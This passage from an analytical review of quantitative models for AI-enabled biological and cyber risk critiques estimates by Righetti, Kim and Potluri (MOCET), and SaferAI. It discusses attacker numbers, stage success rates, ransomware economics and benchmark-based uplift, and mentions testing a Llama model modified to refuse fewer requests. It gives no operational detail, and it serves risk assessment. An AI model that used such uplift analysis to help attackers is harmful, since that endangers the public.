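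A government that can't agree on probabilities might choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the result it got and the best it could have got. With the stages still at 0.02, buying the safeguard can waste at most $50 million a year. Refusing it could cost about $1 billion a year if there are 1,000 attempts and a coefficient of 3, so the rule favours buying. But if the highest plausible values were 100 attempts and a coefficient of 2, the rate would never exceed 0.0064 and the government would never regret refusing. The method doesn't need probabilities, but someone still has to decide which values are plausible.

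The government may do better than either choice by preparing the safeguard now, watching for signs that attempts are approaching the turning point, and paying the full cost only if they do. With an uplift coefficient of 1.5, the turning point is about 370 attempts a year. This plan works only if the government can detect attempts and act before one succeeds.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Bounds and searches cover only the attacks that someone has put in the model. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues consider this the main limitation of current analysis of catastrophic AI risk. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, people can't even complete the list. They also warn of the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer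 future risks only from past experience.

They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a procedure for moving events out of the unimagined group. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again.

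Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The US government gives insurers a hypothetical attack on an American city and asks them to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and injured workers. Insurers have no claims data for such an event, but they can use a precise description to check which customers are in the affected area.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, the procedure gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. It can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague catastrophe may look much less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen. They acknowledge that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty. The underwriters' probabilities are still guesses, and if underwriters hesitate to give very low numbers,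 a long list of scenarios can overstate the total.

Jackson and colleagues report from the workshop that many AI risk models may, for now, be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can still help compare safeguards against the attacks it includes, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit. An analyst can calculate how much risk the missing attacks would have to add to reach that limit. In the three-stage example, the median rate is 0.0027 a year, so unlisted attacks would need to add 0.0073 to reach 0.01. That is 2.7 times the risk from the listed attack, which would be reassuring only if there were some reason to think the list covered most of the danger.

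### Guesses that stay unstated

Defenders of quantitative models reply that refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesses. Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk expresses uncertainty implicitly, by discussing it in prose or by describing several scenarios. People still have to make decisions on the basis of that work. If a government refuses the $50 million safeguard because the risk is "too speculative to quantify", it is acting as if the attack rate were below 0.01 a year. A government that buys it is acting as if the rate were higher. (Either might have other reasons, such as a tight budget or public pressure.)

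This reply is a convincing argument for stating assumptions, but it doesn't justify every number in a simulation. Refusing the safeguard implies only that the rate is below 0.01, so an analyst who adds any of a median of 0.0027, a lognormal curve or independent stages has assumed more than the decision required. Some workshop participants worried that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and suggested aiming for estimates that are right to within an order of magnitude.

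Someone who rejects the simulation can still say what would change their mind. An official who expects 100 attempts a year and refuses the safeguard must think AI makes each stage less than 2.3 times as likely to succeed, or that the stages are harder than the model assumes. Others can then ask what evidence supports that view and whether it would still hold for the next AI system.

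## Biological attack models: two published cases

Two models published in 2025 use guesses like these to estimate the yearly number of victims of AI-assisted biological attacks. One starts by estimating how many people could carry out an attack and how many would try. The other starts with an AI model's answers and estimates how often someone following them would succeed.

The first model, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), covers only epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. Righetti defines a lone attacker as one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, which leaves AI the most room to change the outcome. His estimate leaves out states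 and larger groups, and he suggests reading it as a lower bound on biological risk from AI.

### Six inputs and three groups of people

The model multiplies six inputs:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with the education and money to try. $L$ is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and $O$ is the share of that group who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. $R$ is the share who try in a given year (in the report's first equation, $R$ is total risk). $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. In the basic equation, $A \times R$ is the number of attempts, $L \times O \times E$ is the chance of success, and $D$ is the harm.

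Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Arrows in the table show which values change in his main AI scenario. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
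| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

At baseline, the three groups together produce 0.0081 releases a year, about three-quarters of them from the PhDs. If each release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. The simulation gives a median of 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, STEM graduates become the main source of releases, and the simulated median rises to about 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

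The published values for operational success are inconsistent. Their label describes people the authorities catch, but the numbers are success rates. For the two less expert groups, the rate is 26% in some tables, 33% in another and 50% in the text. Using 26% comes closest to reproducing the results. With 50%, the AI scenario would reach about 2% a year.

### Evidence for each input

The evidence is best for the number of people. Righetti started from American degree statistics, adjusted for fading skills and for people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a global estimate.

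Experts disagreed about the chance of laboratory success, even for a typical biology PhD working outside their own speciality. An earlier report put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Their estimate for PhDs was much lower, at about 11%, and their estimate for STEM graduates was about 1%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

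The survey figures depend on how long people keep trying. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti used terrorist case studies and the survey to estimate that, of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. He combined the two sets of numbers and found that 63% of the expected successes came from the few who persisted for at least a year. To raise the overall rate by much, AI would have to help people who now give up after three to six months.

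To estimate the probability of operational success, he looked at comparable undertakings. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, which he took as a lower bound of about 6%. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists, which gave an upper bound of 78%. Several reviewers of a draft pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able or determined. He raised the estimate to reflect this, since the chain rule uses the probability of each step given success in the earlier ones.

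The share of people who attempt an attack is the weakest input. Righetti compared it with known terrorist plots, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, and with attempts to assassinate American presidents, at about 0.1 per million. Survey respondents gave figures from 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs. He thought some of these were unreasonably high and chose 0.3 per million. Using 1 per million instead would raise the baseline probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.44%.

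Some evidence supports a low figure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that attacks are still extremely rare, although American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. But even the model's rates imply more attempts than the public record shows. Applied to all three groups, they predict two to three people a year worldwide, or about 80 over three decades. One database that Righetti uses lists 13 people who pursued biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Either most attempts are missing from the record, as he suspects, or his rates are too high. Governments may be able to tell which, since they have information on plots that never became public.

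The 20% chance of an epidemic is the product of three guesses, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, rounded up from 0.16. The estimate relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker.

He estimated deaths from the history of natural epidemics, where the average depends on a few enormous events. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

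His stated ranges also show which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, each one's share of the variance is proportional to the squared logarithm of its high-to-low ratio, as in the three-stage example. For biology PhDs, the share who try and the number of deaths each account for about 38% of the variance in the logarithm of yearly deaths, and laboratory success accounts for less than 10%. For STEM graduates, laboratory success accounts for about 21%. Better laboratory trials would therefore do little to narrow the baseline estimate.

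### What crossing the thresholds changes

The AI scenario assumes that future systems cross two hypothetical thresholds. The first requires a randomised trial to find that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a reference virus within three months. The mid-2025 laboratory trial found no such effect on its core tasks. The second requires STEM graduates with AI to write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

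Crossing the first threshold directly changes only one number in the model, laboratory success among STEM graduates. Righetti then assumes that AI would also help the other two groups in the laboratory, and that people without a biology PhD would try twice as often because they would expect to do better. Adding these changes one at a time to the central values gives:

| Inputs changed | Yearly probability of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
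| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| Laboratory success of the other groups as well | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| Frequency of attempts as well | 1.14% | 7.0 |

The trial result alone therefore roughly triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from assumptions that the trial would not test. These assumptions may well be right, since an easier attack may attract more people. But someone who cites the 1% figure as the consequence of a trial result is also relying on a guess about how attackers would respond.

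Crossing the second threshold changes none of the model's inputs. When AI brings less exceptional people through the laboratory stage, their average chance of success at the next stage should fall. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this, so he leaves operational success unchanged. His evidence suggests a success rate of about 20% for novices in general. Using that instead of 26% for the two less expert groups would reduce the overall rise to 5.7-fold, so help with planning contributes to the result even though it doesn't appear as an input.

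He also varied the inputs for STEM graduates on their own. The median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised attempts to one per million. It passed 100,000 when he made both changes.

Another scenario adds AI that helps identify a more dangerous pathogen. This scenario raises the chance of an epidemic after a release from 20% to 30% and the typical death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly probability rises only to 1.3%, but deaths reach 52,000 a year, with an interval from 4,000 to 985,000.

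### Why the table does not multiply out

Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 a year, and a 1.05% chance (his unrounded figure) is about 26,000. Both are nearly twice the figures he published.

The likely reason is that the table mixes means and medians. His 90% interval for deaths runs from 0.1 million to 10 million. A lognormal curve with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million, so his central value of 2.5 million is close to the mean. But the results are medians of 100,000 simulation runs. Dividing 14,000 by 1.05%, or 2,000 by 0.15%, gives about 1.3 million, which is much closer to the lognormal's median. The match isn't exact, so the curve in the simulation may not be a plain lognormal.

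Other parts of the model show the same mixture. The three groups contain 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000 people who could carry out an attack. These add up to 171,000, but the total is given as 89,000. The group figures appear to be means, while the total is a median. The yearly chances of an attack for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but the overall chance is given as 1%. These all look like medians, and the medians of skewed quantities don't generally add up to the median of their total. In many runs at least one group is far above its median, which raises the total.

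The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians over all the runs, whereas expected harm is a mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, their published intervals imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. The increase due to AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, the annual cost of that increase would be more than $400 billion rather than about $100 billion.

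### Eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft with the author's reasoning, gave a range for every input, saw the results the model produced from their answers, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from those results. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

| Median judgement | Baseline | With both thresholds crossed |
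| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to the author's, but they had seen his numbers first, so the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The group's interval runs from the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so it shows how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

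The experts' median answers also show that estimates can be inconsistent when people judge each output separately. The median probability of an epidemic tripled between the two scenarios, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though the inputs for deaths per epidemic were the same in both scenarios.

The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a different version of the author's result, in which he expects a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 deaths a year.

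### Estimates of the total

The experts surveyed for some of the model's inputs also estimated the overall risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting.

These figures cover accidents, states and organised groups as well as lone attackers. If the survey's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers were both right, lone attackers would account for nearly half of all the risk. That seems too large a share for a group he chose for its limited abilities, which suggests that his baseline is too high or the survey's is too low. Different definitions of an epidemic explain little of this, because his range for deaths puts about 95% of his epidemics above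 the survey's higher threshold of 100,000 deaths. The two sources aren't independent, since he helped write the survey.

Experts who estimate the total directly predict a smaller effect from AI than the model produces. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% when the survey asked them to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make the reference virus. Setting laboratory success among STEM graduates to 50% in the model, with the other AI inputs unchanged, gives about 3.6% from lone attackers only. The experts may have allowed for obstacles that the model omits, or they may not have worked through the multiplication. They also expected safeguards to remove most of the increase. Their estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed that AI models were protected against attempts to bypass their refusals and that suppliers of synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders.

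OpenAI's o3 met the condition about virology troubleshooting by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their median forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters and experts a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people who see new evidence revise their estimates as far as they said they would when asked to imagine it.

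Parry and colleagues also asked how results from laboratory trials would change the forecast. After learning that the mid-2025 trial had found no significant uplift, 26 of the 65 returning participants lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast for this case was 0.7%, so a fivefold rise in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk. Participants presumably thought that much of the risk came from people who don't need that help, or depended on obstacles outside the laboratory. Individual forecasts also varied enormously, with the middle half in the first round running from 0.005% to 1%.

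The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a much higher informal estimate in 2025. He guessed that open-weight releases of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded versions existed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. He reasoned that these releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of much deadlier pandemics.

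Greenblatt's estimate is a mean, so it should be compared with the lone-attacker model's mean of about 50,000 additional deaths. It is about eight times the model's median of 12,000, but most of that gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. His estimate also includes groups of more than five people. Greenblatt says it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, which is close to the input for which Righetti had the weakest evidence.

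### Scoring an AI model's answers

In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) ask an AI model for instructions, split each answer into steps and assign each step a probability of success. They multiply these probabilities together, then multiply the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent. This gives the MOCET score, which is the expected number of casualties per attempt. Multiplying it by the number of attempts per year gives the cumulative score.

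They tested the method on a version of Llama-3-8B that others had modified to refuse fewer requests. The model was small and already outdated when the paper appeared. Two annotators with PhD-level training also estimated how likely the model's instructions were to work. The last row of the table shows the yearly calculation redone with their estimates.

| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
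| Chance of success, MOCET | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Chance of success, human raters | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Average casualties per past event | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 18.9 | 0.58 |
| Expected casualties a year, MOCET | 568 | 17.5 |
| Expected casualties a year, human raters | 347 | 246 |

The yearly figures are based on 30 attempts a year with each agent, which is the number of mass murders in 2017 according to an FBI report on shootings in the United States. Using this number means assuming that every such killer would attempt a biological or chemical attack instead, and adding the figures for the two agents would count each killer twice. With one attempt every ten years, the yearly figure of 568 falls to 1.9.

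Thirty attempts a year, each with a 0.82% chance of success, would produce a successful attack about every four years in the United States alone. As a rough check, Kim and Potluri list five major events with this agent since 1975. Their casualty figures also count the injured, and counting only the dead would reduce the yearly figure from 568 to about 92.

The first agent is 32 times as dangerous as the second by the automated method but only 1.4 times as dangerous by the human ratings, because the raters thought the second set of instructions was 14 times as likely to work as the method estimated. Kim and Potluri say that the comparison indirectly supports their method while showing the limits of its assumptions. That support is weak, because the estimates agree closely for only one of the two agents, and two raters can't show which estimate is nearer the truth.

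The step probabilities come from a program that finds the 20 most similar items in a collection of earlier material and uses their success rates. Kim and Potluri checked it on academic and technical question sets, where it gave significantly higher predictions for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This is evidence that the program can recognise correct text, but it doesn't show how often someone following a correct instruction would succeed. Kim and Potluri acknowledge that they assume correct information is enough to estimate the risk. They also assume that the attacker cannot check facts or ask follow-up questions, which could make the score too low.

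Monte Carlo simulation adds little to this method because the step probabilities are fixed numbers. The repeated trials only approximate the product of those probabilities, which can be calculated directly. They reflect chance variation between attempts, but not uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

Kim and Potluri call the framework robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities produces an error of only about 1% in the score. Their derivation compares the true product with a simpler one that gives every step the average probability $p$. If step $i$ differs from the average by $\alpha_i$, then

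$$\ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} (p + \alpha_i) \approx n \ln p + \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i - \frac{1}{2p^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel, which leaves only the small squared term. The claim therefore concerns how unequal the steps are and assumes the average is correct. Even then, the error grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, five 10% above the average and five 10% below, the error is about 5%.

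If the average itself is wrong, the errors no longer cancel:

| Error in each of ten steps | Effect on the product |
| --- | --- |
| Half 10% too high, half 10% too low | 5% too low |
| All 10% too low | 65% too low |
| All 10% too high | 2.6 times too high |

Such errors are likely because one program estimates every step and may set the probabilities too low or too high throughout. In a ten-step plan, average step probabilities of 0.64 and 0.84 would be enough to produce the gap between 1.18% and 16.5%.

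Kim and Potluri conclude that a non-zero score for an openly available model suggests that such models can meaningfully lower barriers for attackers. But the score is a product of non-zero probabilities, so it would be positive even for a textbook. To measure uplift, they would need to compare it with a score for what an attacker could find without the model.

They describe the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates but consider them reliable for assessing safety measures, because a higher chance of success always gives a higher score. Comparing the same AI model before and after a safeguard avoids some of the problems, since the 30 attempts and the casualty figures cancel out. But the method is open to the multiple-stage fallacy, so a model that explained the same procedure in more steps could score as less dangerous.

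## Cyber attack models: nine scenarios and a test against measured results

Criminals attack companies every day, so people who model cyber risk can use records of victims, ransoms and arrests that have no equivalent for biological attacks. They can also watch AI systems attempt whole attacks on simulated networks and compare the success rate with the figure they get by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage. In one published comparison, the two figures differ by a factor of seven.

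In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published nine detailed cyber models by Murray, Quarks and colleagues. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The team chose combinations that had been common in the past, were realistic and seemed likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. They excluded hobbyists attacking power stations, for example, as too unrealistic.

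| | Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected harm with AI of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lone amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Invoice fraud by email | Rises most |
| 2 | One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| 3 | One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Stealing passwords for sale | Rises |
| 4 | Gang of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Knocking services offline | Rises |
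| 5 | Gang of about ten | Small and medium firms | Ransomware | Rises |
| 6 | Gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Falls |
| 7 | Leading state-level unit | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Rises |
| 8 | Leading state-level unit | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Rises |
| 9 | A top state's best unit | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage | Falls |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ mainly in the size of the target, as do 7 and 8. The pairs are meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

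Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The result is expected harm in dollars per year, even for attacks on the power supply that might also kill people.

### A network of conditional probabilities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. For quantities $x_1$ to $x_n$,

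$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

where the parents of $x_i$ are the quantities with arrows leading directly to it. In the cyber models, the AI system's benchmark scores are at the top. Arrows lead from them to the number of actors, the attempts, the stage probabilities and the damage, and from there to total harm. To run the simulation, the analyst sets the scores, draws a value for each factor from the distribution for those scores, and multiplies.

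This lets an analyst enter a new AI system's scores without interviewing the experts again. An analyst who is unsure of the system's abilities can also assign a probability to each of several possible scores. All factors that depend on the same benchmark then use the same sampled score, so they rise and fall together, as they do with a shared uplift coefficient. However, Murray, Quarks and colleagues fixed the scores for their main results, so their intervals leave out uncertainty about what the AI can do.

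Experts were asked to estimate each stage for an attacker who had completed the previous one. The product of their estimates is right only if they pictured an attacker who had completed all the earlier stages.

### From test scores to capability levels

The team considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an LLM mark the answers. They kept Cybench, the set of security puzzles from their earlier elicitation study, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They used the part of BountyBench in which an AI system has to find the flaws, because it is the hardest.

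The models need a single capability level for each benchmark, so the tasks must be ranked by difficulty. Cybench tasks are ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers combined four rankings made with an LLM and asked a security expert to rank some of the tasks as a check.

An AI system at a given level is assumed to solve that task and every easier one, but real systems don't always fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, which is enough to cover the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks (105 in total) but not the 15th. The team therefore treated o3 as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, although three of the five it had solved were in the harder half.

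For Cybench, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, or about 20. They counted the tasks it hadn't attempted as failures and assumed it could solve the 20 easiest, the hardest of which had taken people 45 minutes. Nobody had estimated the uplift for that task. The LLM estimators had covered ten tasks per benchmark, and the closest easier one had taken people 43 minutes. The human experts had covered only five, and their closest easier task had taken 11 minutes, so their Cybench estimates for "current" AI describe a much weaker system than the team had in mind.

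### Ransomware against small companies

Scenario 5 is the only one for which human experts estimated the uplift, and its baseline is published in full. In it, a gang of about ten people steals data from companies with 75 to 250 employees and locks their files.

To estimate the number of such gangs, the team started with 700 affiliates, criminals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the gangs still left got in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about nine, which they rounded to 10, with a 90% interval from 1 to 40.

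They estimated in three ways how many attacks a gang attempts each year. They got 150 from the amount of work involved, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. They chose 200, with an interval from 75 to 500.

The figure of 350 depends on a doubtful step, though it looks like the most factual of the three. The team multiplied three to four successful attacks per person per year by ten members, then divided by an assumed 10% success rate. But most of the counts behind the per-person rate are per affiliate, and the team itself assumes that the average affiliate has about four members. Correcting for this reduces the estimate to below 100.

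The attack has nine uncertain stages. With their most likely probabilities, the chance of completing all of them is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.064$$

The damage per success is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. Rounding the total to $0.8 million gives a baseline of

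$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} = \$102\text{ million a year}$$

This implies about 128 successful attacks a year, which can be compared with real events. The team calculated that the gangs would collect about $20 million in ransoms. If all 3,000 or so people working as affiliates earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't test recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage. It also tests only the product of the other inputs, so twice as many gangs making half as many attempts would give the same result.

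The $102 million figure comes from multiplying central values, without a simulation. Treating the published ranges as independent lognormal intervals, as in the three-stage example, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The 90% interval for yearly harm then runs from about one-twelfth of the median to about 12 times the median, and the number of gangs accounts for just over half of the variance in the logarithm of yearly harm. The team's own curves have different shapes and would give somewhat different figures.

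### Adding AI to the scenario

BountyBench determines the uplift for the number of gangs, their attempts and the earlier stages, while Cybench determines it for the later stages and the damage. Some of these quantities are only weakly linked to their benchmark. Murray, Quarks and colleagues say that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either.

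The following invented uplifts show how the model combines its inputs. Suppose AI raises the first three stage probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.7 to 0.8, and leads to more gangs and more attempts.

| | Baseline | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Probability of success | 0.064 | 0.102 | 1.6 | 43% |
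| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | 1 | 0% |
| Expected harm a year | $102 million | $307 million | 3 | 100% |

No single change is large, but together they triple the harm. The last column uses the team's method of applying Shapley attribution to the logarithm of the risk. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. A factor that falls gets a negative share, and the team then scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%.

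The human experts' discussion of the real scenario shows why better benchmark scores might not settle their disagreements. Some thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was being accepted as an affiliate, which can require a large deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone, at least in countries where the police are weak. AI could save a gang much technical work, but the experts weren't sure gangs would want to launch more attacks if this drew attention to them. Several thought AI would help the weaker gangs most. Whether a victim pays may depend mainly on company policy.

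### Results across the nine scenarios

With AI at the October 2025 level, expected harm rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates are again significantly higher at saturation, when AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The scenario for large electricity companies shows why a jump might occur. The LLM estimators estimated that current systems couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks on these companies, but that a system able to solve the hardest tasks probably could.

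The seven increases are not independent findings. Human experts estimated uplift in only one scenario, and a single LLM estimated it in the others, with one human specialist checking for implausible values.

The decreases in the other two scenarios are probably weak evidence about attackers. In the LLM estimators' rationales, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but a top state unit could limit this problem. Such a unit could stop using a tool that didn't help. The team's other explanation, that the LLM narrowed the baseline ranges, seems at least as important.

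The largest increase is for invoice fraud, where the LLM estimators cited AI's ability to research victims and write personalised emails. This explanation is plausible, but the team acknowledges that neither benchmark measures persuasion. The estimate therefore depends more on the LLM's general assumptions about AI than on the benchmark scores that are supposed to determine it.

No factor is the main cause of uplift in every scenario. The probability of success rises in seven of the nine, but not for data theft or espionage. Harm from data theft still increases because the number of attacks rises substantially. Attempts per actor are never the largest contributor, partly because the LLM estimators expected more attacks to attract more police attention.

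The paired scenarios show no consistent effect of target size. In the ransomware pair, AI increases the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changes the number attacking large ones. In the electricity pair, the number of attackers grows more for the large company, while successful attacks grow more for the small one.

In nearly every scenario, the distribution of yearly harm widens as AI becomes more capable. To find out which factor contributes most to the uncertainty, the team used Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how far the distribution of the result shifts, on average, when the true value of one factor is known. No single factor explained the whole distribution, and the team took this to mean that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one factor could account for 60% of the uncertainty and the other three for the rest.

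Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. They think the results can still be useful for comparing risks, for example to decide which to work on first. But comparisons between scenarios also need care, because the LLM's narrower ranges distort some scenarios more than others.

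The scenarios are also too specific to add up to a total for cyber crime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber crime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $102 million in scenario 5 is about 0.02% of that, so even tripling it would not noticeably change the total.

### Which capability level applies now

The "current" level was already somewhat out of date when the study appeared, because BountyBench's public results did not include the newest systems. Scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled that score later that year.

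*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a dramatic improvement in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in how well AI systems turn software flaws into working attacks. The saturated case therefore probably describes the strongest systems of 2026 better than the October 2025 level does.

There are two reasons not to apply the saturated case automatically. First, it assumes that attackers can use the system without restrictions, but Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards when Halstead and Righetti wrote. Second, the models give the same estimate for every system that solves all the tasks, however capable it is beyond that, so the estimate could be too low for the most capable systems.

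### A measured rate and a multiplied one

Anterola and colleagues built their cyber model while developing common risk thresholds for AI companies. They based their estimates of what AI can do on UK AI Security Institute tests, in which AI agents tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They obtained a success probability of 0.60 from the simulated network and 0.084 from multiplying stage probabilities. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, expected harm is $600 million a year using the higher probability and $84 million using the lower.

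Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the 0.60 came from only ten runs, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.26 to 0.88, well above 0.084.

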